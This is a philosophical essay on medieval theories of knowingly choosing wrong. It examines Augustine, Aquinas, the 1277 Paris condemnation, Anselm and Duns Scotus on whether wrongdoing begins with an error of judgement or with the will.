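To show what sinning for its own sake would look like, Mann invents an interview with a millionaire who bought a Monet and burned it. The millionaire wasn't trying to raise the value of his two other Monets, get publicity, or impress the friend who was there for moral support, though he wouldn't have done it without the friend. He admired the painting, and he wanted to do something aesthetically dreadful for its own sake. The interviewer complains that this amounts to admitting he had no reason. Mann thinks Augustine is in the interviewer's position when he questions his younger self, and that he intends his readers to be equally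 frustrated. On this reading, Augustine is using the theft to argue against Plato. The boy wasn't trying to get anything good, so he can't have mismeasured the goods on offer, which is how Socrates would explain the theft in the *Protagoras*.

Mann answers the argument about the Manichaeans by saying that privation limits what a person can choose but not how he chooses. The pears were good, and so was the will with which Augustine chose to take them, but his choosing could still be entirely without good. This seems right, for the same reason that the argument from privation to the axiom fails.

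However, Mann concedes that in all such cases the agent may pretend to himself that there is some good in the choosing, such as the thrill of doing something forbidden. This concession gives a defender of the axiom almost everything they could want, since people can act for a thrill as they act for any other pleasure.

This is enough to save the axiom if the boy stole in order to feel the thrill. But he may have felt the thrill only because he got what he wanted. A father is delighted when his daughter recovers from an illness, but he doesn't want her to recover for the sake of his own delight. If the boy's pleasure was like this, he already wanted to do wrong, and the pleasure cannot explain why.

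The *Confessions* can't really settle the matter, because Augustine was in his forties when he wrote it and was trying to recall his state of mind on one night in his youth. Gareth Matthews, whom Mann quotes, points out that Augustine never withdraws his claim that his pleasure lay in the act itself. But Augustine never seems satisfied with it. According to *The Theft of the Pears* (2016), he assumes that his desire to steal must have had a cause, but he cannot find any good that he thinks was enough to have prompted it.

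The story is more of a problem for the error thesis. A defender would have to say that the boy overrated freedom, or his friends' good opinion, and would have gone home if he had valued them correctly. That is possible, but Augustine gives little sign of it. He remembers knowing the theft was wrong and enjoying it more for that reason. Mann observes that if the boy had not believed he was choosing the worse thing, the theft would look like the result of a mistake or ignorance, and it would no longer be obvious that he had sinned.

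### Two men who see the same beauty

In the *City of God*, Augustine asks what makes a will bad in the first place. He considers the angels who turned away from God, whose wills were the first to go bad. Suppose something else made their wills bad. If it had a good will, it would not have made another will bad. If it had a bad will, we have to ask what made *that* will bad, and so on back to the first one. If it had no will, it was something lower than an angel, but even the lowest thing is good so far as it exists, and he cannot see how a good thing could make a will evil. He concludes that a will becomes evil by turning from something higher to something lower, and that the lower thing isn't to blame because "the turning itself is wicked".

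He supports this with the example of two men, alike in body and character, who see the same beautiful person. One begins to desire an illicit enjoyment, and the other keeps his self-restraint. The beauty can't explain the difference, because both men saw it, and neither can their bodies or temperaments, which are the same. Secret temptation by an evil spirit can't explain it either, because the man who was tempted still had to consent, and we can suppose that the spirit tempted both men equally. Augustine concludes that they differ only in that one was willing to fall and the other was not.

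Socrates would not accept this. Augustine says that the men have the same constitution, but not that they judge the situation the same way at that moment. Perhaps the nearness of the pleasure deceived only one of them. If Augustine adds that their judgements also match, Socrates will say that they cannot choose differently, and so will anyone who thinks that exactly similar people in exactly similar conditions must do the same thing. The example can't prove that the will alone can make the difference, because it depends on that assumption.

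The case of the two men creates a difficulty for intellectualism, the view that choice follows the intellect's judgement. An intellectualist can say that one man misjudged and the other did not, but we can still ask why, since they had the same eyesight and temperament and faced the same temptation. This answer moves the difference from the will to the judgement without explaining it.

### A deficient cause

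Augustine holds that an evil will has no efficient cause, only a deficient one. An efficient cause is whatever brings a thing about, as a sculptor brings about a statue. An evil will falls short of what it ought to do, and nothing has to produce a shortfall. Augustine compares looking for the cause of an evil will to trying to see darkness or hear silence, which we know only by not seeing and not hearing.

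If nothing made the first evil will evil, then no mistaken judgement did, and the error thesis is false in at least that case. The axiom could still be true in that case, since the will turned towards a lower good.

But a privation can still have a cause. Blindness is Augustine's own example of a defect, and an infection or a splinter can cause it. A room may be dark because somebody blew out the lamp. So even if an evil will is a kind of lack, it might have an ordinary cause.

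Augustine has another reason for locating the source of evil in the will. In Chapter 8 of Book XII of *City of God*, he says that a will becomes evil only if it is willing to, so its failings are voluntary and deserve punishment. If something outside damaged a will as a splinter damages an eye, the person would be a victim. This explains why someone who believes in just punishment would want the will to be the source of its own evil, but it isn't evidence that the will is the source.

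Augustine does say how a will can fail. God can never be defective, but natures that God made out of nothing can be. As Koszkało (2020) points out in *Free Will and Moral Evil*, being made out of nothing is necessary for a fall but not sufficient, because the good angels also came from nothing and did not fall. Likewise, the two men's origin explains why either of them could fail, but not why only one gave in.

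Calling the will a deficient cause therefore means saying that it failed when it did not have to, which is what needed explaining. Augustine comes close to admitting this when he tells his readers not to ask him about something he knows he doesn't know.

The man who resisted raises a further problem. In the next chapter of *City of God*, Augustine warns that if we say the good angels' good will had no efficient cause, people may conclude that God did not create it and that it is as eternal as God. So he needs good wills to have a cause, while insisting that evil wills have none. If the same is true of the two men, then something caused one of them to resist, and we can ask why it didn't do the same for the other. If God helped only one of them, they differed in more than their wills.

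## Knowing choice of wrong in Aquinas

Thomas Aquinas (about 1225–1274), a Dominican friar who taught theology in Paris, thought that some people calmly choose what they know to be wrong, and that even they seek something good.

Aquinas's usual word for wrongdoing is "sin". According to McCluskey's *Thomas Aquinas on Moral Wrongdoing*, Aquinas holds that theologians define sin as an offence against God and philosophers define it as a violation of the order of reason. She argues that Aquinas's explanation of why people do wrong also works in secular terms, although many of his examples are religious.

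### The will as rational appetite

Aquinas calls the will a rational appetite. He uses "appetite" for any inclination of a thing towards what suits it, and he distinguishes three kinds in *The Objects of the Will*. A natural appetite needs no awareness, as when a stone falls. A sensory appetite follows what the senses present, as when the smell of bread makes someone hungry. The will follows what the intellect presents, so people can want things they could never see or smell, such as a promotion or a clear conscience.

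Aquinas argues for the axiom from this general idea of appetite. A thing inclines only towards what resembles or suits it, and everything that exists is good so far as it exists, so every appetite tends towards something good. Where the appetite depends on awareness, its object only has to seem good. The argument has the same weakness as the one from privation, since it draws a conclusion about what attracts people from a claim about what things are.

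Aquinas considers the objection that people want absences, such as not walking or not speaking. He replies that the mind can treat an absence as a thing, and that the will wants it because it seems good. This fairly describes a tired parent who wants silence. But it takes the axiom for granted, because it doesn't rule out that the parent could want silence without seeing any good in it.

The will can also respond to what seems bad, but only by avoiding it. Aquinas suggests calling this "willing-against" (*noluntas*) to distinguish it from willing proper. If he is right, a person who saw only bad in an act could only avoid it.

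### Three sources of sin

If everyone naturally wants the good, wrongdoing needs a special explanation. In *Malice as a Cause of Sin*, Aquinas traces it to defects in the three powers that produce human acts. A defect in the intellect leads to sins of ignorance, one in the sensory appetite to sins of passion, and one in the will to sins of malice. Malice in this sense (*certa malitia*, translated as "fixed" or "deliberate" malice) doesn't require spite. An ambitious man who slanders his colleague to get her job sins from malice, even if he likes her.

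The furious man sins from passion. Téllez Maqueo (2020), in *¿Cabe un voluntarismo en la explicación psicológica de Tomás de Aquino*, finds three ways Aquinas thinks passion can interfere with reason. Passion can take up a person's attention, pull him towards the opposite of what he knows is right, or alter his body as drink does.

So far this is close to Aristotle, but Aquinas gives the will more control. A person can turn his attention elsewhere and recover his judgement unless passion has completely taken away his use of reason. In that case, Aquinas doesn't hold him responsible unless he brought the condition on himself, for example by choosing to get drunk.

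Aquinas also calls this sinning from weakness. The calm man with the rumour, who judges that he should keep silent and speaks anyway, does not clearly fit this account. Aquinas would have to say either that some passion moved him or that he had come to prefer speaking. Téllez Maqueo reports that Bonnie Kent, a historian of medieval ethics, denies that Aquinas recognises any weakness of the *will*, because passion causes the sin.

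Aquinas thinks that emotions can resist reason, as citizens can resist their ruler, and that Socrates was wrong to suppose they obey it as a hand does. But he agrees with Socrates that a person does not sin so long as his knowledge extends to the particular choice in front of him. Téllez Maqueo gives the example of a smoker. Knowing that smoking is bad for people may not stop him, but he would find it hard to light another cigarette if he grasped in detail what twenty years of smoking had done to his own organs.

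This concession is awkward for Aquinas, because the malicious person seems to know exactly what he is doing.

### Accepting a wrong as the price of a good

Aquinas says that a will is disordered when it loves a lesser good more than a greater one. He compares the malicious person to a patient who has a limb amputated to save his life. Both knowingly accept a loss for the sake of something they love more, but the sinner gives up a spiritual good, such as God's friendship, for a lesser good, such as money or pleasure.

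We can set out the ambitious man's preferences in order:

1. He gets the job honestly.
2. He gets the job by slander.
3. He doesn't get the job and doesn't slander anyone.

Aquinas uses a ranking of this kind to answer Dionysius's saying that no one acts intending what is bad. A lustful man, he says, would like to enjoy his pleasure without offending God, but if he can't, he would rather offend God than miss the pleasure. He therefore chooses the offence, though not for its own sake.

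This suggests a way to tell the ambitious man from the perverse one. Suppose the manager offers each man the job before the man says anything. The ambitious man accepts and no longer has a reason to lie, but the perverse man, who wanted to do something wrong, is no better off. Aquinas doesn't allow for a person with the perverse man's preferences. In *The Distinction Of Things In Particular*, another part of the *Summa theologiae*, he says that even an intemperate man aims at sensory pleasure, not at losing the good of reason.

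Aquinas gives more examples in *On Evil*, a set of disputed questions (trans. Richard Regan, 2003). A merchant throws his cargo overboard to save his ship, and a sick man swallows bitter medicine to get well. Both act voluntarily, although neither would do so in other circumstances. Similarly, an adulterer who sees that adultery is wrong but commits it anyway wills chiefly the pleasure and secondarily the wrong. He cannot say that he willed the adultery but not the injustice, a claim Aristotle had already called a contradiction.

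These examples don't quite match the adulterer's case. Losing the cargo is the merchant's means of saving the ship, because it lightens the ship. The wrongness of adultery isn't a means to anything the adulterer wants, and he would be happy to have the pleasure without it. Elsewhere in *On Evil*, Aquinas offers a closer comparison, a man who goes to market to buy something and always finds a crowd there. He doesn't go for the crowd, but he knows he will meet one.

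Aquinas holds people responsible for bad side effects that regularly accompany what they do. If a woodsman fells trees where people hardly ever pass and a branch kills someone, the rarity of such accidents may excuse him. An adulterer has no such excuse, because injustice is part of every act of adultery. This plausibly explains how someone can knowingly do wrong without wanting wrongness for its own sake.

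### What the malicious person does not know

Aquinas nevertheless accepts Aristotle's statement that every bad person is ignorant. In his view, the malicious person knows that his act is bad, and is ignorant only of the fact that the good he hopes to get isn't worth doing wrong for.

So the ambitious man does mistakenly think that the job is worth a slander. Whether this supports the error thesis depends on how he came to think so. If he overestimated the job and therefore wanted it too much, a mistaken judgement explains the slander, and malice is a further kind of ignorance. If he wanted the job too much and therefore came to think that it was worth a slander, the mistake results from what is wrong with his will.

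Asking whether he would have acted without the mistake doesn't settle this. If someone had convinced him that the job wasn't worth it, he would presumably have kept quiet. But he would also have kept quiet if he had wanted the job less, and then he might never have made the mistake.

Aquinas's division of sins favours the explanation that starts with the will. He has already attributed ignorance to the intellect, so a separate category for malice would have little point if malice also began with a mistake. He adds that this kind of ignorance, which he calls ignorance in choosing, neither excuses a sin nor makes it less serious.

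In *On Evil*, however, Aquinas says that bad habits "fetter" reason about particular choices, as passions do, but more permanently. He thinks everyone keeps a correct grasp of the most general moral principles, which he calls *synderesis*, but habit stops people from applying them. This makes it sound as if habit leads to sin by clouding judgement.

These claims are compatible if a disordered will causes the mistake and the mistake then helps to cause the act. The error thesis would then be true if it means only that an error is one of the causes of every wrong act, but false if it means that wrongdoing begins with an error. Socrates needs the second claim if teaching people to measure goods correctly is to cure them of wrongdoing.

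### Habit, despair and presumption

Aquinas has several explanations of how a will comes to love a lesser good too much. The most common is habit. Repeated action becomes second nature, and the person is then attracted to whatever fits the habit. Someone who has repeatedly lied to win promotions, for example, may become comfortable with lying. Aquinas says that everyone who sins from a vicious habit sins from malice, except when the habit is one of minor faults such as idle talk.

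A habit doesn't force anyone to act. Aquinas defines it as something a person uses when he wants to, so a habitual liar can still tell the truth, or can slander someone in a rage and so sin from passion rather than habit. The liar enjoys lying while he acts from the habit, but he can regret it later when he is thinking about something else. Aquinas suspects that such people mostly regret the inconvenience their lying has caused them.

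A bad habit can't explain the bad acts that first formed it, which was also a difficulty for Aristotle. Aquinas says that malice always presupposes some disorder in a person, but the disorder need not be a habit. It can be a bodily condition that inclines someone to a particular sin.

A person can also come to sin from malice when something that held them back is removed. Some people have nothing against a sin itself and avoid it only because they hope for heaven or fear hell. If they lose their hope through despair, or their fear through presumption, they sin from malice with almost no inner resistance.

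Suppose only the fear of being caught was stopping the ambitious man, and he then finds out that the manager never checks such stories. He now acts because he has learned something true. A defender of the error thesis can reply that he was already mistaken, since he never understood why slander is bad apart from the risk to himself. But we have described him as knowing that slander is wrong. He seems to lack any dislike of it, and that lack isn't obviously a false belief.

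### Why malice is worse than passion

Aquinas thinks that a sin of malice is graver than a similar sin of passion. One of his three reasons is that malice comes from the will itself, whereas passion pushes the will from outside. A stronger passion therefore makes a sin less serious, while stronger malice makes it more serious. Another reason is that malice lasts longer. An angry man calms down and is sorry, but a man who acts from a settled habit remains inclined to repeat the sin.

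The remaining reason is that the malicious person is wrong about what to aim for, which Aristotle thought the hardest mistake to correct. The furious man still has a good aim but temporarily loses sight of it.

Aquinas also says that someone in a passion sins while choosing but does not sin *by* choice. The furious man chooses to speak, but his anger leads him to choose what he would otherwise have rejected. The ambitious man's slander starts from his own choice.

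Aquinas considers an objection based on his own point about aims. If ignorance excuses people, the malicious person should be the easiest to excuse, because he is ignorant about the most important thing. Aquinas replies that ignorance in choosing doesn't excuse anyone. This would be harsh if the person's mistake came from bad luck or bad teaching, but it is reasonable if his own will is responsible for it. Aquinas's view that malice is worse than passion therefore seems to depend on the mistake coming from the will.

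### Whether Aquinas is an intellectualist

Commentators have traditionally read Aquinas as an intellectualist, and several of his claims support this reading. He ranks the intellect above the will, and holds that we can want only what the intellect presents to us as good. He agrees with Socrates that knowledge prevents sin when it extends to the particular choice. In *On Truth* he also says that desire never goes against a person's judgement about a particular act here and now.

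Téllez Maqueo describes a reaction against this reading over the past fifty years and discusses three arguments for giving the will a more independent role.

The legal philosopher John Finnis points to cases in which a person judges several options equally good. Someone who wants fruit for breakfast may have no reason to prefer an apple to a pear or a papaya, so the choice depends on the will. An intellectualist can accept this, because the person hasn't judged one fruit to be best and then chosen another.

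Eleonore Stump and Norman Kretzmann emphasise the will's control over thinking. The will can start or stop deliberation, and it can direct the intellect to some features of an option and away from others. The ambitious man might dwell on the salary and refuse to think about his colleague. This gives the will a good deal of power, but it exercises that power by changing his judgement, so he may still be doing what he judges best when he acts.

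Kent goes further and reads Aquinas as holding that the will can reject the means that reason recommends, or decline to pursue an end that reason presents as good. Her evidence includes a passage in *On Evil* where Aquinas says that whatever moves the will does not move it by necessity, because the will can put an obstacle in the way. But in the version that Téllez Maqueo quotes, the will creates this obstacle by turning attention to the opposite side and considering that what seemed good is in some respect not good. That supports Stump and Kretzmann's reading at least as well as Kent's.

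A sentence from *On Truth* is better evidence for her. Aquinas says that however much reason prefers one thing to another, a person doesn't settle on the preferred thing until his will inclines toward it, and that the will doesn't follow reason necessarily. Taken alone, this sounds like voluntarism. It is hard to reconcile with his claim in the same work that desire never opposes the judgement about this act here and now.

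Perhaps the easiest way to reconcile the two is to say that the will helps to decide which judgement becomes final and then acts on it. The ambitious man may judge on Monday that silence is better, but he keeps thinking about the salary until, by Friday, speaking seems better. On this reading, Aquinas accepts the best-judgement claim but rejects the view that wrongdoing begins with an error. Téllez Maqueo similarly finds a "psychological voluntarism" in Aquinas, but agrees that every choice presupposes some deliberation and notes that the will cannot completely stop the intellect from making judgements.

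This compromise doesn't explain why the man kept thinking about the salary. If he judged that it was the best thing to think about, then an earlier judgement explains what his will did, and the intellectualist can ask whether that judgement was mistaken. If he didn't, then his will moved without such a judgement. Aquinas has to face this problem when he explains how a person first goes wrong.

### The carpenter's rule

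One sin can cause another, as when envy leads someone to attack his brother. But Aquinas says this chain of causes can't go back forever, so there must be a first sin that no earlier sin caused. He then has to explain how a will with no fault can make a bad choice.

In *On Evil*, Aquinas answers with the example of a carpenter who needs a ruler to cut wood straight. If he makes a crooked cut without it, the cut is bad because he didn't use the ruler. But leaving the ruler on the bench is not a fault until he starts to cut without it.

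Aquinas holds that human choices should be measured against reason and God's law. Nobody can think about these all the time or is required to, so failing to attend to them is not a fault in itself. The fault begins when a person makes a choice without attending to them.

Aquinas raises a dilemma about what the will lacks before the first sin. If the will ought to have what it lacks, something was already wrong with it before that sin. If it doesn't need what it lacks, the lack is harmless. Aquinas replies that the same lack can start out harmless and become a defect. A man doesn't need to think about the rule against slander while he is asleep, but he does when he begins to accuse his colleague.

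Aquinas thinks the will's freedom to act or not to act is enough to explain the failure to use the rule, so we don't need to look for a further cause. Pleasure can tempt a person, but it doesn't force his will as fire forces a change in water. He adds that God cannot fail in this way because God is his own rule, just as a carpenter could never cut crookedly if his hand were itself the ruler.

### Whether the rule explains the first fault

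The French philosopher Jacques Maritain called Aquinas's account "one of the most original of his philosophical discoveries". Barnwell, in *The Problem with Aquinas's Original Discovery*, argues that it fails. The failure to attend to a rule must be voluntary for the person to be responsible for the sin that follows, but it must also be blameless, because otherwise it would be a sin that needs its own explanation. Barnwell doubts that it can be both, and he considers two interpretations of not attending to a rule.

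Barnwell also considers a case where the rule isn't in the person's mind at all. An adulterer was not thinking about the rule against adultery beforehand, through no fault of his own. If nothing has reminded him of it, it is hard to see how he can be to blame for still not thinking about it a moment later. One possible reply is that recognising the act as adultery should remind him. Barnwell answers that if he recognises this, he already sees that the act is forbidden, so the rule is in his mind after all. Another possible reply is that he has a duty to check every act before he does it. Barnwell finds this too demanding, and points out that it would make the earlier inattention irrelevant, because the man would be at fault just for not checking when he acted.

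Another possibility is that the man has the rule in mind but doesn't choose in accordance with it. Barnwell takes this from W. Matthews Grant, who suggests that a person can have several lines of reasoning in mind and choose by one that leaves out the rule. This fits the ambitious man, who has been thinking about the slander for a week and knows that it is wrong. But if "not using the rule" just means choosing against it, Aquinas's explanation is circular, because it only restates the wrong choice it was meant to explain.

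The objection is that Aquinas either leaves the first fault unexplained or moves the problem back a step. If the man was to blame for not attending, we still have to explain how that fault came about.

The best reply is that Aquinas is explaining how a first fault is possible, not why a particular person commits one. He needs to show that someone can do wrong without an earlier fault, and the carpenter example seems to show this. The duty to check is also less demanding than Barnwell suggests. A competent carpenter doesn't have to ask all day whether he should be measuring something, because picking up the saw is enough to remind him. Similarly, a man who is about to accuse a colleague of theft can fairly be expected to ask whether the accusation is true. Barnwell may be right that the man's earlier inattention then does nothing to explain his sin, but it still matters that the man was not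 at fault before he chose.

The reply is less helpful for the ambitious man, who is like a carpenter with the ruler in his hand who decides to cut by eye. Aquinas can say that he was free to use the ruler and did not. This is true if people have the freedom Aquinas thinks they have, but it doesn't explain why he didn't use it. Augustine's example of two men who saw the same beautiful person leaves the same question open, because either could have resisted and we don't know why only one did.

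Aquinas could add that the man thought the job was worth a slander, but he would then have to explain that mistaken judgement. If the mistake came from the man's failure to use the rule, it can't also explain the failure. If the mistake came first, the wrong began with a mistaken judgement, as an intellectualist would expect, and freedom alone doesn't explain it. The problem is worse for the angels who sinned, because they had no passions or bad habits to mislead them.

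## The will's power to refuse reason's verdict: Paris and Duns Scotus

On 7 March 1277, three years after Aquinas died, Stephen Tempier, the bishop of Paris, banned the teaching of 219 theses at the university's arts faculty. Several of these theses made the will depend on the intellect. Theologians in Paris then had to explain how a person could refuse to do what he judges best, and John Duns Scotus later gave an unusually detailed answer.

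### What the bishop banned

Tempier excommunicated anyone who taught the theses or listened to them, unless they reported it within seven days, but he named no offenders. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Condemnation of 1277*, the historian Roland Hissette could trace only 79 of the 219 theses to the arts faculty writings he examined, with varying degrees of probability. Tempier had consulted a commission of theologians that included Henry of Ghent. Giles of Rome, a theologian also in Paris at the time, complained that some theses were on the list only because of the "obstinacy of a few".

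In *John Duns Scotus*, Williams counts sixteen of the theses as concerning the will and its freedom. These are the most relevant, translated from the *Opiniones*, the Latin document Tempier issued.

| Article | Banned thesis | Tempier's comment |
|---|---|---|
| 129 | While a passion and knowledge of the particular case are both active, the will cannot act against it. | |
| 130 | If reason is right, the will is right too. | Knowledge alone would then be enough for a right will, without God's grace. |
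| 135 | The will is in itself undetermined between opposites, as matter is, and a desirable object determines it as an agent determines matter. | |
| 158 | Once a person has concluded that he should do something, his will is no longer free, and the law punishes people only to correct ignorance and to teach others. | |
| 163 | The will necessarily pursues what reason firmly believes and cannot hold back from what reason dictates. This is not compulsion but the nature of the will. | |
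| 165 | The higher powers of the soul cannot sin, so sin comes from passion and not from the will. | |
| 173 | A rational soul can do opposite things only because it knows contraries. | |
| 194 | The soul wills nothing unless something else moves it. | An error if it means that the object is the whole reason why the will moves. |

The "it" in article 129 could refer to either the passion or the knowledge. If it refers to the knowledge, Tempier was banning the view that Aristotle seems to concede to Socrates, that nobody acts against knowledge he is using at that moment. Article 158 applies the error thesis to the law, since punishing people only to correct their ignorance makes sense if they offend out of ignorance. If article 165 is true, there are no sins of malice in Aquinas's sense, and the man who calmly slandered his colleague to get her job must have acted from some passion.

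None of the 219 theses Tempier condemned is the axiom that people will only what seems good to them. Article 163 is the thesis that the will *necessarily* follows reason. A teacher could reject it and still hold that people always do what they judge best, provided he added that they could have done otherwise.

Williams thinks Aquinas arguably taught both article 163 and article 173, though scholars disagree about whether Tempier was aiming at him. Both sides could cite *On Truth*, where Aquinas writes that desire never opposes a person's judgement about the act at hand, but also that the will doesn't follow reason necessarily.

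### The masters' proposition

About eight years later, the theologians of Paris accepted the proposition that there is no malice in the will unless there is error, or at least some ignorance, in reason. This proposition, which historians call the *propositio magistralis*, or masters' proposition, looks very much like one of the banned theses. Eardley (2006) studies it together with the condemnation in *The Problem of Moral Weakness*.

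The proposition is connected with Giles of Rome, who had probably been a pupil of Aquinas. In 1277 Giles faced proceedings separate from Tempier's decree, and he left Paris. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Giles of Rome* reports that the authorities examined his teaching again in 1285. He took back only part of what they had condemned in 1277, and they let him teach again. The masters' acceptance of the proposition was part of this settlement, so historians usually date it to about 1285.

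If there is no malice without error or ignorance, then a person whose reason is free of both has no malice in his will. This is almost the same as article 130, which says that if reason is right, the will is right too. The masters therefore seem to have approved in 1285 a view that the bishop had banned in 1277.

But the proposition means only that error accompanies malice, and the malice may cause the error. Tempier objected to article 130 because it implied that knowledge could make the will right without grace. If the error comes from the will, however, teaching will not be enough, because a person whose will is still bad will corrupt his judgement again.

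Giles took the proposition to mean that every sinner is ignorant of what is really good, but that this ignorance isn't the first cause of the sin. In his view, the will is already affected by malice and corrupts reason's judgement.

Henry of Ghent gave the will much more independence but could still accept the proposition. In *Voluntarism and the Condemnation of Intellectualism*, Hoffmann (2020) explains that Henry thought the intellect has no control over its own acts, so if people control what they do, they must control it through the will. Henry concluded that the will can choose against the intellect's judgement of what is best. The object a person has in mind is only a necessary condition for the will to act. A man in a dark room needs a light to choose between two doors, but the light doesn't push him through either. For Henry, then, an error can accompany a bad choice without causing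 it, because the will's own disorder produces the error.

Suppose the ambitious man judges that he should keep silent. Henry holds that the man can choose to speak anyway, and that in doing so he comes to think the job is worth a slander. Giles would say that the man's love of the job had already distorted his judgement, and that he then chose what seemed good to him. Both accept that an error accompanies every malicious act, but they reject the error thesis if it means that wrongdoing begins with an error.

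The proposition fits Giles's theory better than Henry's. Giles thinks the will is a passive power that cannot move unless the person has some good in mind. So he can explain why a bad will needs a distorted judgement, at least when the good the person wants is not worth the wrong. Henry has no such explanation. If the man can choose to slander her while still judging that he should not, it isn't obvious why his judgement has to change. He might go on thinking, correctly, that he shouldn't have done it.

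Giles has a different problem, because he says that the will's malice corrupts the judgement and so has to explain where the malice came from. In most people it could come from earlier sins, but earlier sins can't explain the first sin.

### An angel with nothing to mislead him

Medieval theologians believed that God created all the angels good, and that the devil was an angel who sinned. An angel has no body, so bodily passion could not have caused his sin. God had not deceived him, and he had committed no earlier sin that could have left him with a bad habit or impaired his judgement. A reader who doesn't believe in angels can treat the story as a thought experiment, in which we remove the usual causes of wrongdoing and ask whether wrongdoing is still possible.

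Hoffmann's *Free Will and the Rebel Angels in Medieval Philosophy* (2020) sets out the dilemma, already faced by Augustine, that neither a good will nor an evil one can cause the first evil will. Bonaventure, a Franciscan theologian who taught in Paris before Aquinas, answered that no created will is entirely flawless, because every created will can by nature fail.

Anselm of Canterbury had discussed the case in the 1080s in *On the Fall of the Devil*, a dialogue between a teacher and his pupil. The teacher argues that the devil could will only two kinds of thing, what was just and what was to his advantage. The devil couldn't have sinned by willing what was just, so he must have sinned by willing some advantage that he wasn't yet supposed to want and would have received if he had waited.

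To show why an angel needs both kinds of will, the teacher imagines God making one in stages. An angel who could will only his own happiness would want as much of it as he could conceive. He could not restrain that desire, so he would be neither just nor unjust. An angel who could will only justice could not will otherwise either, so he would deserve no credit for being just. Only an angel with both wills can either keep his desire for happiness within the limits of justice or let it exceed them.

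Anselm says that the devil knew he ought not to want what he wanted, but did not know that God would punish him. Anselm adds that an angel who foresaw his own misery could not have chosen it. So the devil would not have sinned if he had known about the punishment. This supports the error thesis only weakly, because he already knew what he ought to do, and would have held back only for his own advantage.

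In Anselm's dialogue, when the pupil asks why the devil willed what he should not have, the teacher replies that he did so only because he willed it. Nothing else drove or attracted his will. The teacher says it was its own efficient cause, if one can speak in that way, whereas Augustine had said that an evil will has no efficient cause.

Aquinas distinguishes two ways of choosing badly when he discusses the devil's sin in question 63 of the first part of the *Summa theologiae*. A person can choose something bad, as an adulterer does, and this always involves some ignorance or error. Or he can choose something good without regard to the rule that governs it, like a man who prays but ignores the Church's order for prayer. Aquinas thinks that an angel could sin only in the second way. The devil wanted final happiness, which is good, but he wanted to reach it by his own natural powers and not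 as a gift from God.

Aquinas says this second kind of sin doesn't require prior ignorance, only a failure to consider something one should. The devil is therefore like the carpenter who cuts without using his ruler. But a carpenter has many things to think about, and he gets tired. An angel has an excellent mind and no such distractions, so it is harder to see why the devil failed to consider what he should have.

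The masters' proposition could cover this case if not thinking about a rule counts as "some ignorance", but the error thesis could not, because no false belief led the devil to sin.

### Why Scotus thinks only the will is free

John Duns Scotus (about 1265–1308) was a Franciscan friar who taught in Oxford and Paris. Hagedorn (2018), in *Thomas Aquinas through the 1350s*, names him and Aquinas as the two leading ethical theorists of the period. Scotus thinks a created will can do wrong without any prior flaw, so he doesn't look for a general weakness or a momentary lapse of attention in the devil's will before the devil sinned.

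Scotus begins by dividing all causes into two kinds, those that act by nature and those that act freely. A natural cause acts whenever the conditions are right, as fire burns dry wood. He puts the intellect in this group. Someone who follows a proof that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles cannot decide not to believe it. The will is free because it can act or not act in exactly the same conditions.

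Aristotle described a rational power as one that can produce opposites. A doctor's knowledge, for example, covers both healing and harming, because knowing what cures a patient involves knowing what would make him worse. In a passage quoted in *Velle malum sub ratione mali* (Soliani 2023), Scotus argues that if knowledge of opposites were enough to produce an action, it would produce both opposites at once, so something else has to determine whether the doctor heals or harms. He concludes that only the will is a rational power in the full sense, and that the intellect is rational only in a qualified sense, because the will needs it. He therefore rejects article 173, according to which knowledge alone gives people the ability to do opposite things.

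An intellectualist will not be convinced, because the doctor who knows how to heal and how to harm also judges that he should heal, and this judgement could determine which he does. Scotus has shown that knowing how to do something isn't enough to make someone do it, but he needs a further argument to show that judging it best isn't enough either.

### Advantage and justice

Scotus takes from Anselm the idea that the will has two inclinations. The affection for the advantageous (*affectio commodi*) inclines the will towards whatever is good for oneself. It is natural, and the will would have it even if it were not free. The affection for justice (*affectio iustitiae*) inclines the will towards things because they are good in themselves, whether or not the person gains by them. Scotus calls it the nobler of the two because it can restrain the desire for advantage, and he thinks the will's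 freedom lies in it. Wicked people have this inclination too, as did the devil, because it is not a virtue that wickedness removes.

Scotus agrees with Anselm that a being with just the first inclination could will only the greatest advantage it knew of. It might make mistakes about its own interests, and teaching it to measure pleasures and pains would improve its behaviour. Socrates describes everybody in roughly this way in the *Protagoras*, but Scotus thinks such a being would not be free and could not do wrong.

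Scotus's distinction gives the clearest account so far of the ambitious man. He can correctly see that the slander would be good for him and that it would be unjust. He doesn't have to overrate the job, because he isn't measuring the two goods on one scale. He follows one inclination when he ought to have let the other restrain it. The axiom still holds, since the job is a good, but the best-judgement claim is now ambiguous, because "best" could mean best for him, which is speaking, or best in itself, which is silence.

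An intellectualist can ask whether he also reached a verdict about what to do, all things considered. If he did, and the verdict was to speak, he made an error after all. Scotus can accept that people reach such verdicts, but he denies that the will has to follow them.

Scotus explains the devil's sin with the same distinction. To want something good for someone, you must first love them. So before the devil could want happiness for himself too much, he had to love himself too much. Then he wanted happiness more intensely than he should, or sooner than God intended, or without earning it. Happiness really was good for him, and he knew the limits he was supposed to observe, but he lacked restraint.

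### Willing, willing against and not willing

In *Scotus's Analysis of the Structure of the Will* (2023), Koszkało says that Scotus formed his view of the will in response to the condemnation, especially article 163. Scotus thought that people are free only if they can oppose their intellect's judgement. One way is to do something else, but he also describes a less obvious way.

A person can will an object (*velle*), will against it (*nolle*), or not will (*non velle*). Scotus counts the first two as positive acts, because in them the person accepts or rejects the object. In the third, the person does neither. Suppose the manager asks the ambitious man whether there is anything he should know about the office. The man can want to tell the story, want it never to come out, or hold off from forming a wish either way.

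Scotus thinks a person holds off from willing by a further act of will, directed at the willing he might otherwise have done. His example is someone who decides to do nothing about an object until he sees it more clearly. But nobody can suspend all willing at once, because he would have to will the suspension, and would then be willing something and nothing at the same time.

Not willing matters most in the case of perfect happiness. In the *Ordinatio*, his own revision of his lectures on the standard theology textbook, Duns Scotus asks whether the will must enjoy its final end as soon as the intellect grasps it. One argument that it must comes from the Persian philosopher Avicenna, who said pleasure is the union of a thing with something that suits it. The final end always suits the will, so the will should always enjoy it.

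Soliani quotes a counter-argument from another of Scotus's works. It has three steps:

1. A power that acts necessarily on an object keeps acting on it for as long as it can.
2. People in this life do not keep willing happiness in general for as long as they could.
3. So they do not will it necessarily.

An opponent could reply that people stop willing happiness only because they start thinking about something else. Similarly, an eye stops seeing something when its owner looks away, but it sees necessarily while it is open and pointed at it. Scotus would answer that the will itself can direct the intellect's attention elsewhere. This answer succeeds only if nothing forces the will to redirect attention, which is what he is trying to prove.

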